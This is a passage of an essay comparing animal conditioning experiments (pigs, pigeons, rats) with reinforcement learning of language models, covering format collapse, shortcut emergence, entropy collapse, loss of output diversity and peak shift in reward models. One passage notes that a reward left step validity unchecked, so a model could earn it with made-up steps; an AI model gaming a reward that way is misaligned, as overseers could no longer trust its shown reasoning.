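Instinct alone cannot explain the drift. *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* (Burgos, 2015) points out that the animals directed their food-getting behavior at objects that were not food, so they must have learned something about those objects. The usual explanation is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another and begins to respond to the first. A pig's food always came after it had handled coins, so it could learn both that depositing a coin earns food and that coins are a sign of food. Learning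 that coins are a sign of food made the pig root at them, which interfered with the deposit.

Lewon and Domjan argue that no trainer can fully separate the two kinds of learning, because a reward always follows both the response and the sights, sounds and objects present during the response.

Burgos describes two sets of experiments that support this explanation. In 1978, Boakes and colleagues trained rats to drop ball bearings into a hole for food or water, but the rats chewed the balls and did other things that delayed their reward. In 1982, Timberlake and colleagues paired a ball with food without requiring the rats to do anything to the ball. These rats behaved toward it much like rats that had to handle it for food, so the pairing alone was enough to produce the behavior.

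The kind of reward affects how an animal responds. In an experiment that Lewon and Domjan describe, a lever slid into the cage shortly before each reward. Rats licked and gnawed the lever when it signaled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when it signaled pleasant stimulation of the brain.

Stimulus substitution, the idea that an animal treats the signal as if it were the reward, seems to explain this only in part. Boakes and colleagues found that rats working for water delivered the balls only moderately faster than rats working for food, a smaller difference than stimulus substitution predicts. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* presents a model that adds inborn predispositions to the learned value of the object. In this model, the learned value makes the coin attractive, and the predispositions determine what the animal does with it.

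On this account, drift need not always be harmful. Timberlake and colleagues predicted that Pavlovian behavior would help when it was compatible with the required response. For example, a chicken that must peck an object to get food should benefit from its tendency to peck at signs of food.

### Pigeons that kept pecking although it cost them food

The clearest test of the Pavlovian explanation is to cancel the reward whenever the animal makes the Pavlovian response. Psychologists first used this method, called an omission procedure, to study salivation in dogs. They began using it with pigeons after Brown and Jenkins discovered in 1968 that pigeons would peck a small disk on the wall, called a key, if it lit up shortly before grain arrived, even though the grain came whether or not they pecked. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key during 160 pairings, and that most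 of these birds first did so between the 20th and 40th. This is called autoshaping, because the birds acquired the peck without a trainer to shape it. Accidental reward could have strengthened later pecks, but it cannot explain the first one. In control groups where the light did not come before food, birds did not peck reliably.

In 1969, Williams and Williams added the omission rule. The key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the bird pecked the key, which cancelled the grain for that trial. All ten birds trained this way from the start began to peck, and nine continued. Other birds, which had previously earned food by pecking, pecked only slightly less when pecking prevented it, and they continued for more than 1,000 trials.

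The pigeons could learn where to peck, but had trouble learning not to peck at all. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes a further experiment in which Williams and Williams lit a second key at the same time as the first. Pecking the first key still prevented the food from arriving, while pecking the second had no effect on it. The pigeons came to prefer the second key, and when the experimenters swapped the two, the birds soon switched.

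In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared trials in which pecks cancelled food with trials in which food came regardless of pecking. They concluded that pigeons are sensitive to losing the food, even though the loss does not stop them from pecking. Pigeons may keep pecking partly because they have more than one kind of peck. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) found that the frequency of long pecks depended on their consequences, while the frequency of very short ones did not. They proposed that the short pecks are part of the normal feeding pattern and that food increases them directly.

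Researchers disagree about how persistent the pecking is. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, exposed 12 pigeons to an omission rule for 17 to 27 sessions. Their pecking nearly stopped, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute, even though some of the birds had previously had more than 160 sessions in which the light and food came together. The light stayed on after a peck in this experiment, but in the 1969 experiment a peck immediately turned it off, and that change may itself have encouraged the birds to peck.

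Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds themselves also differed. Their computer model contains two learning systems. One learns what each action leads to, and the other attaches value to objects that predict food, regardless of what the animal does. The model combines them in a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

score of an action = (1 − w) × value of its consequences + w × value of the object it is aimed at

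where w is how much the second system counts. Suppose pecking has a value of −1 because it loses the food, the lit key has a value of 0.5, and holding back scores 0. These numbers are invented for illustration. With w = 0.9, pecking scores −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35, so the pigeon tends to peck. With w = 0.2, it scores −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, and the pigeon tends to hold back.

The model also explains why the pecking neither disappears nor takes over completely. When the bird holds back, food follows the light and the key becomes more attractive. When the bird then pecks, no food comes and the key becomes less attractive. Lesaint and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to reproduce the general pattern of results, so the model shows only that differences between birds could explain the conflict.

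### Language models with a known history

The Brelands could identify the older habits because biologists had described how pigs and raccoons feed. For most language models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in the pretraining data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models, with either 150 million or 1 billion parameters (weights), from scratch on known mixtures of text.

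With few exceptions, the mixtures contained general mathematical text plus one or more collections of solved problems. Each collection had a recognizable format:

| Collection | Number of problems | Format of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Computer code |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Computer code in a different style |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language |

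The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the format affected the reward only if it affected the answer. Most runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO.

In every mixture tested, the model converged on the format of a single collection. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections was writing almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format before it finished its first pass through the training questions. Its accuracy rose most during the same period.

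The winning format was not always the most common one at the start, or the most accurate.

| Model and collections | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million; TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM | Accuracy rose |
| 150 million; TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares; TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 | Accuracy dropped during the switch and again near the end |
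| 1 billion; all three collections | Ordinary language least common; TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language | More accurate than the small model trained on the same mixture |

In most runs, the small models moved to the format in which they had been most accurate after pretraining, usually TinyGSM's simple code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such code suits a small model, while a larger one can reason correctly in ordinary language. The same pretraining data and reward produced different habits in models of different sizes.

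Training also affected details within a format. TinyGSM's programs begin with a short description of the problem. A model trained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around this description, but came to use one kind consistently during reinforcement learning.

With a KL penalty coefficient ten times as large, the model still favored TinyGSM but kept some answers in ordinary language, and its accuracy was about the same. Training with GRPO also led to one dominant format, though less smoothly. Expert iteration, which has the model generate many solutions and then trains it on the correct ones, shifted the formats only mildly. The researchers think the shift was probably small because each round restarts from the original pretrained model.

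### Why most of these runs are not instinctive drift

The pigs moved from a behavior that earned a lot of reward to one that earned little. The language models usually did the opposite. The model whose outputs went from 62 percent OpenMathInstruct1 to almost all TinyGSM gave up its most common habit because another earned more reward, as the law of effect predicts. A pig making the same kind of change would start out rooting its coins and end up carrying them straight to the bank.

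The order of learning also differs. The pigs learned a new behavior, and an old one later replaced it. In *Echo Chamber*, all the competing formats came from pretraining, so reward selected among old habits and did not have to overcome them.

Only the run with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 resembles instinctive drift. The model had already been using a more accurate format, but it settled on a less accurate one. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode.

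The formula for softmax updates in the previous section suggests a possible cause, because it strengthens each kind of answer in proportion to how common that kind already is. If a model starts with 62 percent of its answers in one format and 28 percent in another, the first format produces more correct answers overall unless the second is at least 2.2 times as accurate (62 ÷ 28). Correct answers in the common format could therefore be reinforced more, and the model might improve within that format before the better one spreads. This does not explain why the run with four copies, which started with similar shares, went the other way.

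Even if this explanation is right, it differs from what happened to the pigs, because it depends on correct answers in the inferior format earning reward. In the omission experiments, pecking earned no reward, and many pigeons still pecked.

A language model should respond to such a rule more like the pigeons of Sanabria and colleagues. Suppose a model uses a habit with probability p, and an answer earns 0 with the habit and 1 without it. The average reward is then 1 − p, and the formula gives

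change in the habit's logit ∝ p × (0 − (1 − p)) = −p(1 − p)

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so training reduces the habit on average. The simulated pigeons keep pecking because a cue that predicts reward is attractive to them, and the formula has no separate term for that attraction. If a habit that always loses reward persists in a real network, the explanation would have to be something outside the formula, such as random sampling or shared weights.

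Hunger has no obvious counterpart in language model training either. For example, multiplying every score by ten has no effect in standard GRPO, because the algorithm divides by the scores' standard deviation, which also grows tenfold.

### Whether reward training only amplifies what pretraining supplied

*Echo Chamber* and the random-reward experiments both support the view that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies behavior the model already had. Reward also cannot strengthen an answer the model never produces, which supports the same view. Researchers often test this view by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem at least once in, say, 1,024 attempts, reinforcement learning may only have made an existing solution more frequent.

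Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found evidence against the strongest version of this view. They used an artificial puzzle in which the model rewrites strings of letters. One rule might replace *ae* with *c*, and another might replace *bc* with *a*. In pretraining, the model saw only chains in which each step applied a single rule. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a particular letter, and it earned a reward if it reached that letter and wrote its steps in the right format.

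The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts. The two rules above turn *bae* into *bc* and then *a*, so a valid shortcut goes directly from *bae* to *a*. The reward didn't check whether individual steps were valid, so a model could also have earned it by making up steps.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then began to combine them. By about the 12,500th training iteration, combined steps were more common than single ones. On later problems, the model reused shortcuts it had already found, and it made relatively few invalid ones.

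The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts because it copies everything in a successful answer, including wrong steps that did no harm. GRPO also learns from failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters. They first taught it to simplify logic circuits one element at a time, using invented symbols so that it could not rely on what it already knew. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the problems that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterward, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, each with 40 problems.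 It also correctly applied one type of shortcut in seven of nine test circuits, although nobody had demonstrated it and training had never required it.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more conservative conclusion. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Each problem asked for either the result of a calculation or the starting number that led to a given result. They first showed the model solutions that worked forward, solutions that worked backward, or a mixture of both, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

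| Solutions shown beforehand | Accuracy on longer problems before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned to choose the forward method when the problem gave the starting number and the backward method when it gave the result. Models that could use only one method did not develop the other, and remained poor at the problems their method did not suit.

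This result also qualifies what *Echo Chamber* found. When 90 percent of the training problems favored the forward method, the model used it in about 90 percent of its answers, because it was matching methods to problems. Reward did not force it to use one method for everything. A habit can therefore become much more common because the training problems call for it. The problems in GSM8K are fairly similar, which may be why a single format could become dominant there.

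In both 2026 studies, the effect of reward training depended on the training that came before it. In the string puzzle, shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had included runs of several reductions in a row. About the same number of isolated reductions was not enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that their model learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if it had already seen chains of two.

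They disagree about whether reward can produce something new from such ingredients, partly over what counts as new. A shortcut from *bae* to *a* did not appear as a step in pretraining, but it combines two steps that did. The tasks also differed. Abdulsalam and colleagues made the familiar route too long to fit, so only a shortcut could earn the reward on the harder problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set no such limit, and a model that had seen both methods already had one that worked for every problem.

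## How reward narrows behavior to a few fixed forms

When many behaviors earn the same reward, an animal often settles on one of them and repeats it. The small language models that dropped all but one format during reinforcement learning behaved similarly. Experiments with pigeons show that reward usually narrows behavior, but a different rule for earning the reward can keep it varied. Some of the lost behaviors are mistakes, so how much the narrowing matters depends on which ones disappear.

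### Seventy ways to earn food

Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave 12 pigeons two keys to peck and a five-by-five grid of lights. Each trial began with a light in the top left corner. Each peck moved the light one place, down for one key and across for the other. The bird earned food by moving the light to the bottom right corner, which took exactly four pecks on each key. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food.

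Four pecks on each of two keys can come in 70 orders, and all 70 earned food. Each bird still developed one dominant sequence, usually four pecks on one key followed by four on the other. In Schwartz's later *Interval And Ratio Reinforcement Of A Complex Sequential Operant In Pigeons* (1982), which had the same requirement, each bird's dominant sequence made up more than 80 percent of its sequences.

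When Schwartz stopped the food, the sequences became much more varied, so the birds could still behave in other ways. Antonitis had seen a similar pattern in 1951 with rats that earned food by poking their noses anywhere along a slot 50 centimeters wide. The rats came to poke in only one or a few places, then spread out again when the food stopped. They had narrowed their range even though no part of the slot carried a penalty.

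When reward stops, variety sometimes returns only in part. In a 2001 experiment by Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs, rats pressed far less after the food stopped, but their most common sequences remained the most common. Only the rarest sequences made up a somewhat larger share than before.

### The dispute over rewarding variety

Schwartz next tried rewarding variety. In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (1982), a pigeon still had to peck each key four times, but it earned food only if its sequence differed from the one before. No bird produced more than a few different sequences or earned more than half of the available food. The birds did no better after Schwartz had trained them to alternate between two sequences. He concluded that the pleasure of a reward makes animals repeat whatever preceded it, even when they get less food by repeating it.

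Page and Neuringer (1985) suspected that Schwartz's pigeons failed so often because of the penalty for a fifth peck on either key. Eight pecks on two keys can form 2⁸ = 256 sequences, and only 70 of these have four pecks on each key. A bird that pecked at random would therefore fail most of the time, however much it varied. Page and Neuringer simulated such a bird, and it earned food on 29 percent of trials, compared with 36 percent for Schwartz's real birds. They then dropped the four-and-four requirement and rewarded any eight pecks that differed from the previous eight, and their pigeons earned food on more than 90 percent of trials.

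Psychologists call this rule a lag schedule. On a lag *n* schedule, a response earns food only if it differs from each of the previous *n* responses. The rule above is lag 1, which a bird can satisfy by alternating between two sequences, so a mild requirement may just produce a new fixed pattern. When Page and Neuringer increased the lag from 5 to 25, the share of different sequences rose, then fell slightly at 50.

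A lag schedule also withholds food whenever a bird repeats itself, and withholding food can increase variety on its own. Page and Neuringer tested for this with a yoked control, in which they replayed the pattern of rewarded and unrewarded trials from the lag schedule regardless of what the bird pecked. The birds varied their sequences much less in the yoked phase, although they received the same amount of food on the same trials. In another experiment, pigeons learned to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary when they were red.

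In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) accept that lag schedules increase variety but doubt that the birds learn variation itself. On a lag schedule, each sequence stops earning food for a while after the bird has used it, while other sequences still earn it. Every favorite therefore undergoes repeated, brief extinction. A yoked bird can keep repeating its favorite and still get food from time to time, so the control does not rule out extinction as the cause of the variety.

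They also question whether the fifth-peck penalty explains Schwartz's results. In Page and Neuringer's first experiment, birds facing the penalty earned less food than birds without it, but produced almost the same percentage of different sequences. Both groups had to pause for half a second between pecks, which Schwartz had not required. Such pauses can make sequences more varied, though nobody has fully explained why. In an experiment by Morris that Nergaard and Holth describe, fewer than 32 percent of pigeons' sequences were varied enough to earn food when the birds could peck freely, compared with about 75 percent when they had to wait two seconds after each peck.

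The objections concern how a lag schedule works and do not strengthen Schwartz's general conclusion. In *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People*, Neuringer writes that reward often leads to repetition but does not have to. However, Nergaard and Holth note that even on schedules that require variety, animals repeat themselves more as the next reward approaches, and so lose some rewards. The tendency to repeat is still present, and the requirement for variety has to counteract it.

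### Rarer reward and greater variation

Behavior can become more varied when reward becomes less likely, even if reward doesn't stop completely. In *Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation* (Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell, 2010), six pigeons pecked a colored circle on a touchscreen. The color indicated how likely the trial was to end with food, from 100 percent down to 0.6 percent. Each bird pecked about 80,000 times over 66 sessions.

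When food was less likely, the birds' pecks varied more from left to right, and so did the time between pecks. The variation in location showed no detectable change as the chance of food fell from 100 to 12.5 percent, but a very clear increase as it fell from 12.5 to 4.4 percent. The share of pecks that hit the circle did not change consistently, so the birds had not just become less accurate.

The duration of the pecks did not become more variable when food was less likely, although the duration of rats' lever presses had in an earlier experiment. The vertical location of the pecks varied most when food was certain. The researchers attribute this to the food cup below the screen, which seemed to draw the pecks downward when the birds expected food.

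Stahlman and colleagues suggest that it makes sense for an animal looking for food to vary its behavior more when reward is unlikely, because it risks less by trying something new and gains more if it finds a better source. But the effect depends on what the animal must do to earn the reward. Grunow and Neuringer found in 2002 that rats that had to vary their behavior a lot to earn food varied it slightly less when food became rarer.

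### Entropy and rewards for correct answers

Researchers who train language models usually measure variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the sum is over all options. If a pigeon used all 70 sequences equally often, its entropy would be ln 70, or about 4.25. If it used one sequence 80 percent of the time and divided the rest evenly among the other 69, its entropy would be about 1.35. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 70 in the first case and just under 4 in the second. Psychologists often use a version of this measure, the U value, which ranges from 0 for a single repeated sequence to 1 for an even spread.

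Rewarding a model only for correctness does nothing to preserve a variety of correct answers. A policy that always solves a problem the same way scores as high as one that solves it in 70 ways. Training can also favor whichever correct answer was more common at the start, as it did in Geodesic's toy models.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive when an update lowers entropy. For a small step, the result is

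change in entropy ≈ −covariance(ln p, change in logit)

The covariance is positive if training mostly raises the logits of options that are already likely. Since the change in an option's logit depends on its advantage, rewarding a likely option lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it.

Suppose a model uses method A for 90 percent of its answers and method B for the other 10 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If only A earns reward, entropy falls steadily toward 0 during training. If only B earns reward, entropy first rises to 0.69, when the two methods are equally common, and then falls toward 0 as B takes over. Entropy can rise during training, but a reward that favors one method eventually lowers it.

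The model's entropy mostly falls from the start of training. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between an answer's probability and its reward was high early on and stayed mostly positive afterward. A pretrained model is usually more confident in correct answers, so the reward tends to favor answers that are already likely.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, without a KL penalty or any other measure to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy fell sharply at first and then continued toward zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

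The researchers found that a simple formula described the relation between entropy and performance:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and dataset. exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model chooses among at each step, and accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. For example, if *a* were 10 and *b* were 60, a model choosing among effectively two tokens per step would score 40 percent, and one with no uncertainty left would score 50 percent. On this account, the model can score at most *b* − *a*.

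Cui and colleagues used the formula and only the first 36 steps of training to predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. They describe the model as trading entropy for reward, but caution that studies with other models or training data have found different patterns. The good fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement, because the same updates could cause both.

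Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an additional reward for entropy that applied whenever entropy fell below its original level. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising and eventually passed that of a model trained without the additional reward, so the model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

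In response to the collapse, Cui and colleagues developed a method that protects entropy by applying a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents the method, reports that in their own experiments it raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2 percent. The ceiling in the formula therefore applies to training without this protection and is not a fixed limit of the model.

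Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell further when the training problems were less varied. Clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can grow, also contributed. When they raised the limit from 20 to 28 percent, giving rare tokens more room to gain, entropy no longer collapsed. Removing clipping slowed the decline but did not prevent it, so clipping cannot be the only cause.

*UloRL* (2025) attributes much of the loss to rewarding tokens that a model was already almost certain to produce. When the researchers excluded these tokens from training, entropy rose in all three models they tested.

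Entropy collapse can also reinforce itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that a model with low entropy tries fewer new approaches, so it finds fewer new successes and keeps strengthening the few approaches it still uses. Shaping has the same weakness because it also depends on variation.

When a pigeon stops getting food, its behavior becomes more variable, which may help it find something else that works. But a language model whose rollouts all fail learns nothing from them, so its policy stays as narrow as before. Nothing in the basic algorithm makes it explore more when rewards become rare.

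### Similar stories and similar ideas

Creative writing also becomes more uniform during post-training, even though it has no single correct answer. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an early finding by Kirk and colleagues that models trained with human feedback produced less varied output than models that had only imitated example answers.

More recent work suggests that much of the loss occurs before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The checkpoints came from three training programs:

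- Think imitated step-by-step solutions written by two other models.
- Instruct started from a Think checkpoint and imitated a broader mixture of answers.
- RL-Zero went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Think and Instruct then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of answers, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

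| | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest effect overall. This seems to conflict with the findings on entropy collapse, but the measurements are quite different. Cui and colleagues measured uncertainty about the next token on the problems used in training, while Karouzos and colleagues compared the meaning of whole answers across many kinds of task. Reinforcement learning did have a large effect on some tasks close to its training. On GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, it alone removed 37 percent of the original variety from Instruct.

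For story prompts, the pretrained model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 effectively different stories. After the full Think or Instruct training, this fell to about 2.6. The wording became more varied during this training, so a count of different phrases would not have shown the narrowing. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons, probably because its training did not reward good stories.

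The judge compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalize a model for writing much the same story 16 times. The trained model may be a better choice for someone who wants one story, but it may not be for someone who wants 16 ideas.

Different models may also be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared models released over three years on open-ended requests and on a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They found that the variety of the answers fell significantly over time. They call their analysis preliminary, and it does not separate the effect of reward from that of other changes in training.

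Narrowing is not inevitable in language models either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied outputs than the data they are supposed to match. Training on examples from that data can reduce their variety to the level of the data, or increase it in models that are too uniform.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Part of the narrowing may come from the people who rate the answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer text that feels familiar and is easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct. They then used two pretrained models to estimate how typical each answer was. Raters tended to rate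 the more typical answer as more helpful.

The evidence is indirect because two equally correct answers can differ in other ways. The more typical answers may also have been clearer, so the preference may partly reflect quality.

*Verbalized Sampling* shows how even a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose the score for an answer is

score = true quality + α × ln π₀(answer)

where π₀ is the pretrained model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the bias. If training maximizes this score with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

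π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Suppose the pretrained model tells one joke twice as often as another that is just as funny. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, γ is 6 and the ratio becomes 2⁶, or 64 to 1. A weaker KL penalty makes the effect stronger. The bias matters most where many answers are equally good, because there it acts as a tiebreaker.

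The model can still produce the less typical jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, instead of a single answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. This recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. But when Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, accuracy often fell and variety generally did not recover.

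### When the loss of variety matters

Much of a pretrained model's variety consists of wrong answers, which aren't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring variety both among all answers and among only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38 percent of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers, and the rest came from eliminating wrong ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, 83 percent remained, so most of the lost variety was among acceptable answers.

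A model can also produce less varied output overall without producing less variety among its good answers, as shown by work from Shypula and colleagues cited in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). For example, a trained model that gives three different good answers offers the user more choice than a pretrained model that gives ten different answers, eight of them useless.

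Uniform answers to a problem with one correct solution may not harm the user. They matter more when the user plans to draw several answers and choose the best, because 16 nearly identical attempts are little better than one. Narrowing can also make a model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, their model assigned higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two shrank. Both problems were worse when entropy fell further.

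Variety is part of what users want from creative work, so *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats predictable or repetitive output as the main way a model can fail at it. The lack of variety is clearest when the task is to be random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among equally likely options, and more than 94 percent of the responses named the same one. On some prompts, the logits of two options differed by more than 14, which makes one over a million times as likely as the other. This is a serious problem for researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents, because a thousand simulated people may all give the same answer.

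## Why reward models trained on comparisons can prefer exaggerated versions

Reward can also shift a preference beyond the rewarded examples. Pigeons that get food for pecking at one color, but not at a similar one, often peck most at a third color that was never rewarded. Psychologists call this peak shift. A reward model learns from a similar contrast, between an answer people preferred and one they rejected, and it may give its highest scores to answers more extreme than either. However, the mathematics behind the two effects differs, and a reward model's scores may have no peak.

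### Hanson's pigeons

In 1959, the psychologist H. M. Hanson published an experiment in which pigeons earned food by pecking at a yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers. Four groups also saw a second light, of 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers depending on the group, and earned nothing for pecking at it. Hanson then tested the birds on 13 wavelengths. According to *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* (Gray, 1970), 21 of the 24 birds showed a peak shift, meaning that they pecked most at a wavelength shorter than 550, on the side away from the unrewarded light. On average, every group pecked most at 540.

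Livesey and McLaren (2009) point out in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* that pecking fell sharply at 530 nanometers and below. The peak had moved, but the birds had not learned to prefer ever shorter wavelengths.

### Spence's two curves

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence published the usual explanation in 1937. Reward at 550 nm builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which spreads to similar colors in a bell-shaped curve. The lack of reward at 560 nm builds a tendency not to respond, called inhibition, which spreads in a second bell-shaped curve. The animal's response to any color depends on the difference between excitation and inhibition at that color.

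Suppose both curves have a width (standard deviation) of 20 nanometers and inhibition is half as strong as excitation. The response to wavelength *x* is then

response = exp(−(x − 550)² ÷ 800) − 0.5 × exp(−(x − 560)² ÷ 800)

where 800 is twice the square of the width.

| Wavelength | Excitation | Inhibition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.325 | 0.068 | 0.257 |
| 540 | 0.882 | 0.303 | 0.579 |
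| 544 | 0.956 | 0.363 | 0.593 |
| 550 | 1.000 | 0.441 | 0.559 |
| 560 | 0.882 | 0.500 | 0.382 |

The response is strongest near 544. A bell curve is almost flat at the top, so moving from 550 to 544 lowers excitation by only 0.044. Inhibition is on a steeper part of its curve and falls by 0.078. Much further out, both curves approach zero, so the bird has little reason to peck.

Hanson expected a larger shift when the two lights were more alike. Whether Spence's theory predicts this depends on how strong the inhibition becomes. The table compares two assumptions about that strength with Hanson's results, using the same widths as before.

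| Unrewarded wavelength | Predicted peak, inhibition half as strong | Predicted peak, inhibition just strong enough to stop pecking at the unrewarded light | Hanson's average peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 546 | 534 | 540 |
| 560 | 544 | 537 | 540 |
| 570 | 544 | 543 | 540 |
| 590 | 548 | 549 | 540 |

Hanson thought his results confirmed the prediction, but Gray notes that the average peak was the same in all four groups. Another prediction, that the peaks would be lower when the lights were more alike, also failed. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports that chicks showed a smaller shift after learning to tell apart two similar colors than after learning an easier distinction. This fits the first assumption better than the second.

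Under both assumptions, the shift shrinks once the two stimuli are far apart. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* (Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes peak shift as happening particularly with similar stimuli. In the extreme case, the unrewarded stimulus differs from the rewarded one in something other than color. Gray reports that pigeons trained this way still responded most to the rewarded color.

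### Supernormal stimuli

Animals can also respond too strongly to exaggerated objects without training. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described birds that tried to sit on an oversized dummy egg instead of their own eggs. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. An article in The Scientist gives sugary drinks and huge-eyed stuffed animals as examples that people have made for themselves.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between supernormal stimulation and peak shift. It made little difference whether an animal had learned its reaction or inherited it.

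When a change to a stimulus only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, animals respond most to something close to what they know. Other changes make the stimulus more intense, as when a sound gets louder. The response then often keeps rising and can be considerably stronger than the response to anything familiar.

Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference open-ended if it does not decline anywhere in the range under consideration, though it might still decline outside that range. They argue that a bias in the animal choosing a mate is enough to start and drive the exaggeration of ornaments.

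### When the peak does not shift

On Spence's account, unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel the shift. If 540 and 560 both go unrewarded, their inhibition balances and the peak stays at 550. *When time matters* (Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay, 2026) used this kind of arrangement with people, in a game where a blue-green rectangle usually predicted lightning, while a slightly greener one and a slightly bluer one never did. A rule like "the greener, the more likely" fails in this game, so the researchers expected responses to peak at the trained color.

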